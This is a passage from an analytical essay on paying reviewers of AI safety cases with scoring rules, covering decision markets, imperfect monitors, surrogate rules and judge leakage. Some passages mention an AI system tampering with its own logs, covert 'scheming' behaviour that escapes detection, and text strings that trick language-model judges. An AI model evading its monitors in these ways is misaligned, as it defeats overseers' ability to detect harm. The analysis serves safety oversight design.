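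The payer could instead pay $100,000 for every report and, after a lottery deployment, deduct 100 times the usual penalty for error. The expected payment is the same, but a reviewer who had reported 0.10 would owe $8 million after an incident. Someone has to bear that risk, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that transfers such a risk from a market's organiser to a third party.

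### Decision markets

A decision-maker could let many people bet on the results of each possible action and use the prices to choose an action, instead of paying one reviewer. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999 and suggested cancelling bets on the actions not taken.

Chen and colleagues show that cancelling bets when a system is blocked can reward lying. Suppose the market's probability of an incident after deployment is 0.04, and the last trader has found a flaw and believes the probability is 0.10. The market pays each trader for how much they improve the Brier score. If the trader moves the estimate to 0.10, the decision-maker blocks the system and cancels the bet, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader understates the risk by moving the estimate only to 0.05, the decision-maker approves the system and the trader expects to earn $110.

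Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, also fix this by dividing by the chance of the action. Traders buy tickets that pay out if the decision-maker takes a particular action and a particular outcome follows. A winning ticket pays $1 divided by the chance of the action. If a system has a 1% chance of deployment, a ticket on an incident pays $100, and a trader who believes a deployed system has a 10% chance of an incident values the ticket at ten cents. Traders don't need to know the chance of each action in advance, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being taken. They can't lose more than they paid for their tickets.

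The decision-maker still has to take bad actions occasionally, which is a serious obstacle for a regulator. It is harmless in a simulation, such as the one that *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses to study software agents that learn from payments of this kind.

### Deploying against the reviewer's advice

A lottery may be acceptable if money can compensate for the harm an incident causes. The decision-maker in the earlier example gains $5 million from a safe deployment and loses $95 million from an incident, so deploying a system with a 0.10 probability of an incident loses $5 million on average. Randomly deploying 1% of such blocked systems therefore costs about $50,000 per blocked system, which is less than the reviewer's fee.

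The harms in AI safety cases can be much worse. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the target limit for the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million. If a system had a 0.10 probability of causing such an event, a lottery that deployed it with 1% probability would create a one-in-a-thousand chance of the event, ten thousand times the limit. To stay within the limit, the lottery could deploy at most one such system in a million, and the payer would have to promise up to $100 billion if a system was deployed.

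Chen and colleagues concede that a decision-maker's commitment to risk a bad action may not be credible, so reviewers might not believe it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often can't commit to sufficiently bad actions, and may not know exactly how likely they are to take each action. If a regulator released a system despite a warning and people died, the regulator could hardly defend the decision as a way to keep reviewers honest.

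A lottery confined to borderline cases is easier to defend. Suppose systems with reports between 0.05 and 0.07 have a 10% chance of deployment, with payments multiplied by ten. Systems with higher reports are always blocked, and the reviewer gets a fee of $93,490, which is the expected score at 0.07. Honesty is then strictly best for probabilities up to 0.07. But deploying a system with a probability of 0.06 loses $1 million on average, so the lottery costs the decision-maker about $100,000 each time such a system comes up. That seems a lot to pay to extend honest reporting from 0.05 to 0.07.

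A limited release could replace the lottery if every system went through it, whatever the reviewer reported. The payer would then always have an outcome to score, but only for a forecast about the limited release. If only systems with unfavorable reviews went through it, a reviewer whose true estimate was 0.03 could report 0.06 to trigger the limited release and collect nearly $100,000 for predicting that a small trial will go well, instead of $97,090 for an honest report.

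Even a trial for every system may reveal very little. Suppose 1% of users get access and each user is equally likely to cause an incident, independently of the others. An incident probability of 0.10 for the full release becomes about 0.001 for the trial, and 0.05 becomes about 0.0005. A reviewer who believes the trial probability is 0.001 but reports 0.0005 loses about three cents on average. Some harms also appear only at scale, and others, such as theft of the model, could do their full damage after a small release. A limited release therefore suits frequent, minor harms better than catastrophes, and even for those harms it is only a proxy for full deployment.

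### Warnings that change the result

So far the report has affected only whether the system is deployed, but a developer who reads a worrying report may also fix the problem before deploying. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard whenever the reported probability of an incident is above 0.05, and the safeguard cuts the actual probability from 0.10 to 0.02. Then no report can be accurate, because the probability is 0.02 after any report above 0.05 and 0.10 after any other.

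*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. The forecast looks wrong because people acted on it. Similarly, a reviewer whose warnings led to fixes could have a record that looks alarmist.

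The Brier payment also encourages the reviewer to soften the warning. If the developer releases the system either way, a report of 0.10 earns $97,400 on average, because the safeguard has made incidents rarer than the reviewer said. A report of 0.051, just high enough to make the developer add the safeguard, earns about $97,944, though it matches neither the risk with the safeguard nor the risk without it.

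The remedy is a conditional forecast, such as a probability of 0.10 if the developer releases the system as submitted and 0.02 if it adds the safeguard. The payer scores only the forecast for the version that the developer releases. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct conditional forecasts always exist if the report can affect the outcome only through the conditions it names. A published review could affect the outcome in other ways, by showing attackers where the system is weak or by making the monitoring staff more alert. The contract would then have to include publication and monitoring among the conditions.

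### Steering towards the predictable option

A reviewer who gives conditional forecasts can be right about each version, but can also influence which version gets scored. The expected squared error of a forecast is p(1 − p) + (p − r)², where p is the probability of the outcome and r is the probability reported. An ordinary forecaster controls only the second term. A reviewer whose report determines which version the developer releases also controls the first, and gains by steering the decision towards the version whose outcome is easiest to predict.

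Suppose the reviewer believes the probability of an incident is 0.04 for the system as submitted and 0.01 with an expensive safeguard. The decision-maker would accept 0.04, so an honest report leads to release without the safeguard, and the reviewer's expected payment is $96,160. If the reviewer instead claims 0.06 for the system as submitted, the developer has to add the safeguard. The reviewer's expected payment is then $99,010 for an honest forecast of the safer version, and nobody tests the claim of 0.06.

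In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation. They prove that the payment can strictly reward only a good recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value to the decision-maker. Rewarding accuracy about anything else leads the expert to recommend predictable actions over good ones. In their example, a Brier-type rule pays more for recommending a bad action with one certain outcome than for recommending the best action, which has many equally likely outcomes.

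The formulas that avoid this problem are equivalent to giving or selling the expert a share in the decision-maker's project. With a 0.1% share in the gains and losses above, the reviewer would earn $5,000 from a safe deployment, lose $95,000 after an incident and get nothing after a block. Approval is then worth $5,000 − $100,000p to the reviewer, which is positive exactly when p is below 0.05. To learn the reviewer's estimate of p as well, the payer can offer more shares at rising prices and see where the reviewer stops buying. These shares differ from shares in the developer, whose value would leave out most of the harm to the public.

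The $95,250 fee is consistent with this result. When the only question is whether one kind of incident occurs, p determines the expected value of approval, so a payment that elicits the expected value also elicits p. If a safety case covers both minor incidents and catastrophes, the payer can strictly reward an honest estimate of the total expected loss, but not of each probability separately.

Boeken and colleagues find that if the best action is always better than the others by some minimum amount, a bonus for accuracy can't change the reviewer's recommendation as long as the bonus is smaller than the reviewer's share of that amount. For the reviewer with a 0.1% share, approving and blocking differ by at least $1,000 unless p is between 0.04 and 0.06. A bonus of just under $1,000 therefore can't change the recommendation outside that range, but it could distort the borderline cases, where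 the reviewer's advice matters most.

Another proposal is to subtract an estimate of the unpredictable part, p(1 − p), from the squared error, so that the reviewer no longer gains by steering the decision. The estimate requires at least two observed outcomes for each action the decision-maker could take. This might work for a reviewer who assesses a hundred similar deployments, but not for the release of a single new model.

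Hudson points out a problem with shares: the decision-maker must put a value on every outcome, which for a regulator includes valuing lives. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that when several experts advise, no expert may profit from the project's failure, so the payer can't let sceptical reviewers bet against a system.

### Paying reviewers for being more accurate than each other

Hudson's own solution needs at least two reviewers, but it doesn't need a lottery or shares. Each reviewer gets a fixed fee plus their score minus the average score of the others, which makes the scoring zero-sum. If one reviewer steers the decision towards a more predictable option, everyone's score rises equally, so nobody gains.

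Suppose two reviewers each have a fixed fee of $50,000, and the decision-maker uses the lower of their two reports. If both believe and report that the risk is 0.10, the decision-maker blocks the system and each gets $50,000. If one reports 0.05 instead, the system is approved, and that reviewer expects to lose $250 to the other. Suppose instead that both believe the risk is 0.03 but report 0.10. Either could switch to 0.03, get the system approved and expect to gain $490. In every stable outcome, the decision-maker makes the right choice.

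Going by the lower report ensures that one honest reviewer is enough to get a safe system deployed. With two reviewers, Hudson shows that averaging the reports also works for a decision-maker who maximises expected value. He also proves that, among formulas that treat all actions, outcomes and reviewers alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this result. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts about some of the options not taken can use a lottery limited to options that would be acceptable if everyone knew the true risks.

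Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the actions overall became much worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, the forecasts and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. These networks learned from a training signal in a toy problem, so the experiment is weak evidence of how paid professionals would behave.

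The theory assumes that all the reviewers know the same true probabilities, that each responds optimally to the others, and that they care only about their scores. If one reviewer also gains $5,000 from approval, they will report 0.05 even though it means losing $250 to the other reviewer, and a decision-maker who goes by the lower report will approve the system.

Differences in knowledge may be harder to deal with, because finding what others miss is a large part of a reviewer's job. Suppose one reviewer has found a flaw and estimates the risk at 0.10, while the other has missed it and reports 0.03. A decision-maker who uses the lower report approves the system. A decision-maker who averages the reports would block it if both reviewers were honest, and the reviewer who found the flaw would earn only the fixed fee. But if that reviewer guesses the other's report and reports 0.07, the average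 is 0.05 and the system is approved. They then expect an extra $400, because deployment gives them a chance to prove more accurate than their colleague.

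## Theory: when the verifying test is imperfect

In the examples so far, after the system had run for 12 months, everyone learned whether an incident had occurred. In practice, the payer learns only the result of the verifying test. Monitors miss some incidents and flag some events that were not incidents. Let z be 1 if the test shows an incident and 0 if it doesn't. The miss rate e1 is the chance that z is 0 when an incident occurred, and the false-alarm rate e0 is the chance that z is 1 when none did. To isolate these errors, suppose for now that the system runs regardless of what the reviewer reports, and that the reviewer has no stake other than the payment.

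### Predicting the monitors

A scoring rule rewards the reviewer for predicting whatever the payer scores the report against. If that is z, the report with the highest expected payment is the probability that the test shows an incident:

p × (1 − e1) + (1 − p) × e0.

If the test has a miss rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and a reviewer believes the probability of an incident is 0.10, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078. Reporting 0.078 earns the reviewer only $48 more on average than honestly reporting 0.10, but the faulty test also reduces the loss from larger lies. A report of 0.05, which gets the system approved, earns $30 less on average than the honest report, compared with $250 less when the test is perfect.

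The distortion can raise or lower a report. A reviewer who thinks an incident has a probability of 0.01 does best to report about 0.026, because at low probabilities false alarms outnumber missed incidents. The two errors cancel at a belief of about 0.048, which happens to be close to the approval threshold of 0.05, so only reviewers with beliefs between 0.05 and 0.052 would wrongly get a system approved. If the monitors never raised false alarms but still missed 40% of incidents, that range would widen to between 0.05 and 0.083.

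### Undoing the errors in the payment

If the payer knows both error rates, they can build them into the payment. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted a method from machine learning, where programmers train models on data with some wrong labels. Their surrogate scoring rule starts from any strictly proper rule S and pays

R(r, 1) = [(1 − e0) × S(r, 1) − e1 × S(r, 0)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

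R(r, 0) = [(1 − e1) × S(r, 0) − e0 × S(r, 1)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

where the second entry in R is the test result z.

To see why this works, suppose an incident occurred. The test shows it with probability 1 − e1 and misses it with probability e1, so the reviewer expects

(1 − e1) × R(r, 1) + e1 × R(r, 0).

Substituting the two formulas gives two S(r, 0) terms, with coefficients −e1(1 − e1) and +e1(1 − e1), which cancel. The coefficient of S(r, 1) is (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1 × e0, which equals 1 − e1 − e0 and cancels the denominator, leaving S(r, 1). The same steps give S(r, 0) when no incident occurred. The payment averaged over the test's errors therefore equals the score against the truth, so the honest report is again strictly best.

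With K = $100,000, a belief of 0.10 and the same error rates, the payments are:

| Report r | Expected Brier payment, uncorrected | Surrogate payment if test shows no incident | Surrogate payment if test shows incident | Expected surrogate payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $92,730 | $102,853 | −$52,319 | $90,750 |
| 0.078 | $92,808 | $102,302 | −$43,215 | $90,952 |
| 0.10 (honest) | $92,760 | $101,759 | −$36,172 | $91,000 |

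As with a perfect test, the honest reviewer expects to be paid $91,000 and the lie costs $250. But when the test shows an incident, an honest reviewer now owes about $36,000 instead of receiving $19,000 as they would with a perfect test. The payer could add $69,000 to every payment so that no reviewer ever owes money, which would raise the honest reviewer's expected fee to $160,000.

### When the correction breaks down

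The formula divides by 1 − e1 − e0, so it fails when the two error rates add up to 1. With a miss rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, for example, the test shows an incident 2% of the time whether or not one occurred, and no formula can extract information from it. (If the sum is above 1, the test is wrong more often than a random one, and the formula works by reading its results in reverse.)

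Trouble starts well before the sum reaches 1. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give the variance of the payment as

q(1 − q) × [S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)]² / (1 − e1 − e0)²,

where q is the probability that the test shows an incident. For an honest report of 0.10, the standard deviation is $24,000 with a perfect test and about $37,000 with the test above. If the monitors missed 90% of incidents it would be about $165,000, and the reviewer would owe $881,000 whenever the test showed an incident. The average would still be $91,000, but few reviewers would sign that contract.

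The payer must also know the error rates. Suppose the payer thinks the miss rate is 0.20, but it is 0.40 and the reviewer knows this. The reviewer's best report is then 0.10 × 0.58/0.78, or about 0.074. This is further from 0.10 than the 0.078 the reviewer would report with no correction, because the payer has corrected fully for false alarms but only partly for misses. The effect on decisions is worse, since reviewers with beliefs up to 0.067 now report 0.05 or less.

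The best report is more sensitive to errors about the false-alarm rate. If the payer has the miss rate right but thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.02 when it is 0.04, the best report rises to 0.131. This two-percentage-point error moves the report further than a twenty-point error in the miss rate, because false alarms can occur in the nine cases out of ten where there is no incident.

The rates are hard to measure. The payer could stage incidents and count how many the monitors catch, but 100 staged incidents would leave a standard error of about five percentage points, and real incidents may be harder to notice. Liu and Chen prove that payments will be close to correct if the payer estimates the rates from enough data, which in their scheme comes from other people's reports. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a forecasting project that used such estimates. But small errors in the payments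 can still lead to larger errors in the reports. If expected payments are off by up to $125, a reviewer may gain up to $250 by lying, which is enough to make someone who believes 0.10 report 0.05.

Meteorologists have a related problem because their records of past weather contain errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses corrected scores that Ferro proposed in 2017 to allow for such errors. The correction depends on an assumed model of the errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies it to two datasets that disagree, scoring forecasts against each in turn while treating the other as the truth. A payer with two incident records, such as the developer's logs and an independent audit, could do the same and see how much the fee changes. This would not help with incidents missing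 from both records.

### Changing the forecast or replacing the test

The payer can also correct the forecast instead of the payment. The payer converts the reviewer's report r into the implied probability of a positive test, 0.02 + 0.58r, and applies the Brier payment to that probability and z. *Properization* (2018) derives a general version of this method after showing that one published correction for errors in weather observations is not proper. The payments stay between zero and K, so the reviewer never owes money, but the incentive is weaker. Moving a report from 0.10 to 0.05 costs the reviewer $84 instead of $250. Raising K to about $297,000 restores the $250, and the payment then differs from the surrogate payment only by an amount that depends on the test result and not on the report.

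A payer might do better to replace the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) replace the outcome in the Brier formula with a proxy, a number between 0 and 1. They prove that the resulting rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average.

Suppose a panel investigates the system after deployment and estimates how likely an incident was. If the true probability is 0.10, the panel is equally likely to say 0.04 or 0.16. A reviewer who reports 0.10 receives $99,640 either way. One who reports 0.05 receives either $99,990 or $98,790, an average of $250 less. The incentive is the same as with a perfect test, but there is no longer an $80,000 gap between the payments for an incident and for no incident. In an experiment on real forecasts of political events,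 Witkowski and colleagues found that with four or fewer questions, scoring against a proxy identified the better of two forecasters slightly more often than scoring against actual outcomes, probably because the proxy scores varied less.

An unbiased panel is hard to find. If the panel's estimates average 0.07 when the true probability is 0.10, the reviewer does best to report 0.07. Nobody observes the true probability for a single system, so the payer could detect this bias only by comparing many estimates with many outcomes. Liu and colleagues describe their surrogate rule as a special kind of proxy rule that starts with a biased test and removes the bias by calculation. With this rule, the payer can at least try to measure two error rates instead of hoping that the panel is right.

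### Why fines for wrong reports go wrong

A simpler contract would fine any reviewer who reports a low probability of an incident, say 0.05 or less, if the test then shows an incident. An honest reviewer who believes and reports 0.03 would have a 3.7% chance of paying the fine, and slightly more than half of that chance comes from false alarms.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) analyses the same difficulty in a home exam. Students report their own scores, and the examiner can retest some of them under supervision. If a retest reveals competence exactly, the examiner can retest a fraction of the students and give the lowest possible grade to anyone whose result differs from their claim. If retests are noisy, an honest student may have a bad day and look like a cheat. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest students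 get at least the grade they deserve on average, rather than in every case.

In their simplest scheme for noisy retests, a student who claims a competence of t between 0 and 1 has a probability t of being called in. A student who isn't called in gets a grade of t + 0.25, and one who is gets twice the retest score minus 0.75. Working through the averages, a student with true competence c who claims t expects

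0.25 + 2ct − t²,

which is highest when t = c. A student with a competence of 0.8 expects 0.89 from an honest claim and 0.85 from claiming to be perfect. The examiner never needs to decide whether a particular student lied.

This scheme requires retest scores to equal the student's competence on average, a condition that a monitor who misses 40% of incidents violates. It also requires grades that can go as low as −0.75. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if negative grades are forbidden, no scheme of the kind they consider beats a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks. A payer of safety reviewers has more freedom than an examiner, because a fee doesn't have to match anyone's competence and the payer can add a fixed sum to keep it positive.

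### Flaws that hide their own effects

Liu and colleagues prove that the surrogate rule is strictly proper when the test's errors are independent of the reviewer's evidence, given whether an incident occurred. Safety reviews could easily break this condition. A reviewer might discover that the system can interfere with its own logs, an ability that makes an incident more likely and harder to detect.

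Suppose the monitors miss 40% of incidents across all systems, and the payer has measured this correctly, but they would miss 80% of incidents caused by the flaw this reviewer has found. The reviewer believes the probability of an incident is 0.10, so the test will show one with probability 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.038. Under a surrogate rule built on the average miss rate, the reviewer's best report is (0.038 − 0.02)/0.58, or about 0.031. The payer therefore rewards the reviewer for a report that gets the system approved, even though the average is correct. A safety case about covert behaviour, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, seems especially exposed to this problem, because part of the danger is that the behaviour escapes detection.

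Research on training AI models provides some evidence on errors of this kind. In one common method, an automatic verifier marks a model's answers and the marks serve as rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a "backward" correction that, much like the surrogate rule, needs both error rates and becomes noisy as the verifier gets less informative. It also describes a "forward" correction that needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers. When the wrong labels tracked the model's own errors, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates. That result concerns a different formula and a learning algorithm instead of a paid person, but in both cases an average error rate can't correct errors that depend on what is being judged.

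### When the report changes the monitoring

A favourable report may itself weaken monitoring. Suppose the developer releases the system either way, but after a report of 0.05 or less it cuts the monitoring team, and the miss rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If the payer still uses 0.40 in the surrogate rule, a reviewer who believes the risk is 0.10 expects $91,000 from reporting honestly and about $95,400 from reporting 0.05, because the lower report makes the monitors less likely to detect a failure.

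If the payer knows both miss rates, they can use 0.70 in the formula after a low report. The lie then costs $250 again, but a reviewer who had reported 0.05 would owe about $215,000 if the reduced team found an incident. It is easier to fix the level of monitoring in the contract before the review starts. Monitoring can still change in ways nobody planned, such as when staff watch a system less closely because an expert has called it safe.

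Reviewers may also help decide what counts as an incident. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a member of Congress who bets on a vote. The member may know more than the public about how the vote will go, and can also help decide it. If a reviewer who reported 0.05 under the Brier payment sat on the panel that classifies a doubtful event, their payment would differ by $90,000 depending on the panel's verdict.

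A reviewer with a scored fee can also profit by influencing the definition beforehand. If the reviewer had to define severe harm, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did, they could choose a definition so narrow that an incident was almost impossible, report a probability near zero, and expect nearly $100,000. The report would be honest, but the decision-maker would learn little about the system from it.

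### How much influence over the judge a contract can tolerate

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies payment for advice when language models may read the reports, make the decision and judge the results. His proposal, settlement factorization, lets a report influence the decision but keeps it out of the process that produces the verdict used to pay its author. Real institutions will rarely achieve this separation completely, so he derives a condition for how much leakage they can tolerate. Honesty is strictly best for the reviewer if

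m > D + 2 × L × ε.

The terms are:

- m, the honest margin, is the smallest amount by which an honest report beats a dishonest one in expected payment, when the payer uses a reference verdict that the report can affect only through the decision.
- D is the most that the reviewer could gain from the decision itself by misreporting, such as $5,000 from repeat business.
- L is the largest amount by which the verdict can change the payment for a given report.
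- ε, the leakage, is the largest difference between the probability that the actual judge finds an incident and the probability under the reference verdict, given the same report and decision.

The monitoring example shows why the definition of ε mentions the decision. If approval leads to weaker monitoring, Della Penna counts the effect as a reduction in m. Only influence that bypasses the decision counts as leakage, for example when a judge has read the reviewer's persuasive report.

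Leakage appears twice because it can lower an honest reviewer's pay and raise a dishonest reviewer's. Suppose a reviewer earns $100,000 for correctly predicting whether an event with a 50% chance will happen, and the judge finds that it happened 55% of the time, whatever the reviewer says. Predicting "yes" earns $55,000 on average and predicting "no" earns $45,000. With L = $100,000 and ε = 0.05, the $10,000 gap is 2 × L × ε. The reviewer profits from knowing the judge's bias, without influencing the judge.

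### Why the margin needs grades

The Brier payment can never meet Della Penna's condition, because m, the smallest margin over all lies, is zero. A reviewer who believes 0.10 and reports 0.1001 loses a tenth of a cent, and the loss shrinks toward zero as the report gets closer to the belief.

The payer could allow only two reports, "high" and "low", and use the V-shaped payment, which pays $95,000 for a correct "high", $5,000 for a correct "low" and nothing otherwise. This rules out tiny lies, but the margin favoring the truthful report can still be tiny. A reviewer who believes 0.051 expects only $100 more from "high" than from "low", and the difference shrinks to zero as the belief approaches the threshold of 0.05. To keep the margin above some positive minimum, the evidence must also come in grades, with no possible belief too close to the threshold.

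Suppose the evidence can lead only to a belief of 0.02 or 0.10. At 0.10 the margin is $5,000, as before. At 0.02 the reviewer expects $4,900 from "low" and $1,900 from "high", a margin of $3,000. So m is $3,000 and L is $95,000. If the reviewer could gain at most $1,000 from the decision, the condition holds as long as ε is below about 0.0105, so the guarantee is lost if the report can shift the judge's probability by slightly more than one percentage point.

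Evidence about AI systems comes in many grades, so a payer would usually have to accept small lies and try to prevent large ones. How well this works depends on the payment curve. Suppose the judge is one percentage point less likely to find an incident after a report of 0.05 or less. Under the Brier payment, that reduction is worth $900 to a reviewer who reports 0.05, which makes reporting 0.05 a profitable lie for anyone with a belief up to about 0.145. Under the V-shaped payment, the same reduction is worth $50 and makes the lie profitable only for reviewers with beliefs between 0.05 and 0.0505.

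### Larger payments and captured judges

Raising the payments can overcome a reviewer's interest in the decision. Multiply every payment by c, and the margin becomes c × m while D stays the same. But the verdict now changes the payment by c × L, so the condition becomes

c × (m − 2 × L × ε) > D.

In the two-grade contract with a leakage of 0.01, the bracket is $3,000 − $1,900 = $1,100. If approval is worth $5,000 to the reviewer, multiplying the payments by five is enough. With a leakage of 0.02, the bracket is −$800, so no multiplier satisfies the condition.

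A contract that fails the condition might still work, because the condition is strict enough to cover the worst kind of leakage. But Della Penna shows that larger payments can make things worse. In the example of the biased judge, multiplying the payments by ten raises the profit from calling "yes" from $10,000 to $100,000, because the reward for predicting the judge grows along with the reward for predicting the event. The same problem arises if the reviewer's interest in the decision grows with the size of the contract.

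The payer then has to reduce the leakage, for example by using an independent reference verdict in a random share a of cases, which cuts the leakage to (1 − a) × ε. With m = $3,000, D = $1,000, L = $95,000 and ε = 0.02, the payer would need to do this in just over 47% of cases. The selection must be random and independent of the report, or the reviewer will lie where a reference verdict is least likely. The payer must also be able to buy a reference verdict for every case selected.

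Hiding the report from the judge is cheaper, but a summary, a shared set of definitions or the reviewer's writing style might still influence the verdict. Della Penna notes that a language model judge may also favour text it generated itself, which could reward a reviewer who drafts reports with the same model. *Checking the Checkers* describes training automatic judges to resist strings of text known to trick them into accepting wrong answers. The training cut false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42, but a new search still found strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

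A payer can measure leakage by giving the judge a randomly drawn report in place of the reviewer's and seeing how often the verdict changes. Della Penna proves that a reference verdict made this way has at most twice the leakage of the best possible one. Such experiments can prove that leakage exists, but when verdicts can take many forms, no feasible number of trials can establish that it is below a given level. He therefore recommends building a limit into the process, for instance by adding enough random noise to the verdict that no single report can change its probabilities much.

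### Bad tests and good luck

A dangerous system may run for 12 months without causing an incident, and a perfect test will then correctly show none. If a reviewer rightly puts the probability of an incident in that period at 0.10, this happens nine times out of ten. The payer shouldn't count those nine cases as misses by the test, because an ordinary proper scoring rule already allows for luck.

If a system with an unsound safety argument goes a year without incidents, that is luck when the payer has asked for the probability of an incident, but a test error when the payer has asked for the probability that the argument is unsound. In the second case, incidents serve as a test of soundness. The reviewer from the first section gave the argument a 20% chance of being unsound, with a probability of harm of 0.42 if it was unsound and 0.02 if it was sound. The test therefore has a miss rate of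 0.58 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and a surrogate rule with those rates would reward the reviewer for reporting 0.20.

The payer can more safely ask about incidents than about luck, even though a decision-maker would like to know whether the argument holds. The values 0.58 and 0.02 are the reviewer's own opinions, and the payer can't measure them by staging incidents, as they could for monitors.

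Luck still makes it hard to tell good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose one reviewer correctly reports 0.10 and another reports 0.05 on the same systems. With a perfect test, the less accurate reviewer earns $750 more whenever there is no incident and $9,250 less when there is one. The payer would need 576 independent cases for the better reviewer's expected lead to reach two standard deviations, or almost 1,370 with the imperfect test and the surrogate rule. Forecasters of political events can be compared faster because they disagree by more and the outcomes are less lopsided. Witkowski and colleagues estimated that 30 known outcomes identified the better of two such forecasters about 82% of the time. A longer scoring period would give a dangerous system more time to cause an incident, but it would not make the monitors better at noticing one.

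## Theory: rare harm, laborious review and late payment

The examples so far use an incident probability of 0.10, far above the yearly limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues sketched for the worst harms. When harm is that rare, it almost always fails to occur whether the reviewer was careful or careless, so a payment based on the outcome can do little to distinguish the two. To isolate this problem, suppose the system runs whatever the reviewer reports, the verifying test is perfect, and the reviewer has no other stake.

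### The price of understating a small risk

Suppose a reviewer believes the probability of an incident is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 100,000. Under the Brier payment with K = $100,000, the false report lowers the expected payment by K × (0.001 − 0.00001)², or about 10 cents.

The Brier payment can be higher, on average, for the worse of two forecasts. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, points out that when the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400. With K = $100,000, the forecast of zero earns an average of 10 cents less than a forecast of the true probability would, and the forecast of 1 in 400 earns 22.5 cents less. Jewson considers 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt at a small probability and zero a failure, and wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which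 amounts to the logarithmic rule.

The logarithmic rule responds to the ratio between belief and report instead of the difference. With a scale factor of $100,000, the same lie costs

$100,000 × [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))],

which is about $360. But the reviewer who lied would owe $1.15 million after an incident, and an honest one would owe $691,000.

A V-shaped rule that bends at 1 in 10,000 does fairly well without penalties. It pays $99,990 if the reviewer reports a probability above the bend and an incident occurs, $10 if the reviewer reports one below the bend and no incident occurs, and nothing otherwise.

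| Rule | Expected cost of the lie | Payment after an incident, honest report | Payment after an incident, false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $0.10 | $200 | $2 |
| V-shaped, bend at 1 in 10,000 | $90 | $99,990 | $0 |
| Logarithmic | $360 | −$691,000 | −$1,151,000 |

If payments must be between zero and $100,000, a reviewer who believes the chance of an incident is 1 in 1,000 can lose at most $100 in expected payment by reporting a lower risk. The honest report can pay more than the lower one only if an incident occurs, and then by at most $100,000.

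*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a rule for earthquake forecasters that looks more like an ordinary fee. A forecaster who reports a probability r of an earthquake receives K(1 − r) whatever happens, and pays a penalty of K times the logarithm of 1/r if an earthquake occurs. If K is $100,000, a forecaster who reports 1 in 1,000 gets $99,900 in a year without an earthquake, and one who reports 1 in 10 gets $90,000. Understating the risk again costs about $360 on average, and the penalty after an earthquake is the same as under the logarithmic rule.

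### Penalties the reviewer cannot pay

A reviewer who doesn't have $1.15 million can't pay a penalty of that size. Suppose a reviewer can lose at most $200,000 before going bankrupt. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty after an incident exceeds $200,000 for every report below about 0.135, so the reviewer loses the same $200,000 whether the report was 0.001 or 0.00001. If no incident occurs, the honest report of 0.001 costs the reviewer $100 and the false report of 0.00001 costs $1. The false report therefore gains the reviewer $99, whereas it would lose them $360 if they could pay the full penalty.

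Economists therefore often design contracts under limited liability. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) define this in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* as a condition that the agent (here, the reviewer) never has to pay the principal. They note that without it, the principal can often pay nothing on average and leave the agent with all the risk. A payer using a logarithmic rule could meet the condition by forbidding reported probabilities below 1 in 100,000 and adding $1.15 million to every payment, but would then spend about $1.15 million on each review to create an incentive worth $360.

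### What the payment buys in effort

A reviewer also needs a reason to read the safety case. Under the Brier payment, an honest reviewer with belief q expects K × [1 − q(1 − q)]. Reading the case replaces the starting belief p with an updated belief q, which equals p on average. The expected gain from reading is therefore

K × [average of q² − p²],

or K times the variance of the updated belief.

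The reviewer in the running example starts with a belief of 0.10. Suppose reading the case settles whether its argument is sound, which moves the belief to 0.02 with probability 0.8 or to 0.42 with probability 0.2. The variance of the belief is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256, so reading the case is worth $2,560.

A real review takes far more work than that would pay for. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each of the six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The $2,560 comes to $640 per person-month. If a person-month costs $10,000, the labour costs $40,000, and K would have to be about $1.56 million to cover it. The reviewer's expected fee would then be $1.46 million, and they could collect most of it without reading the safety case.

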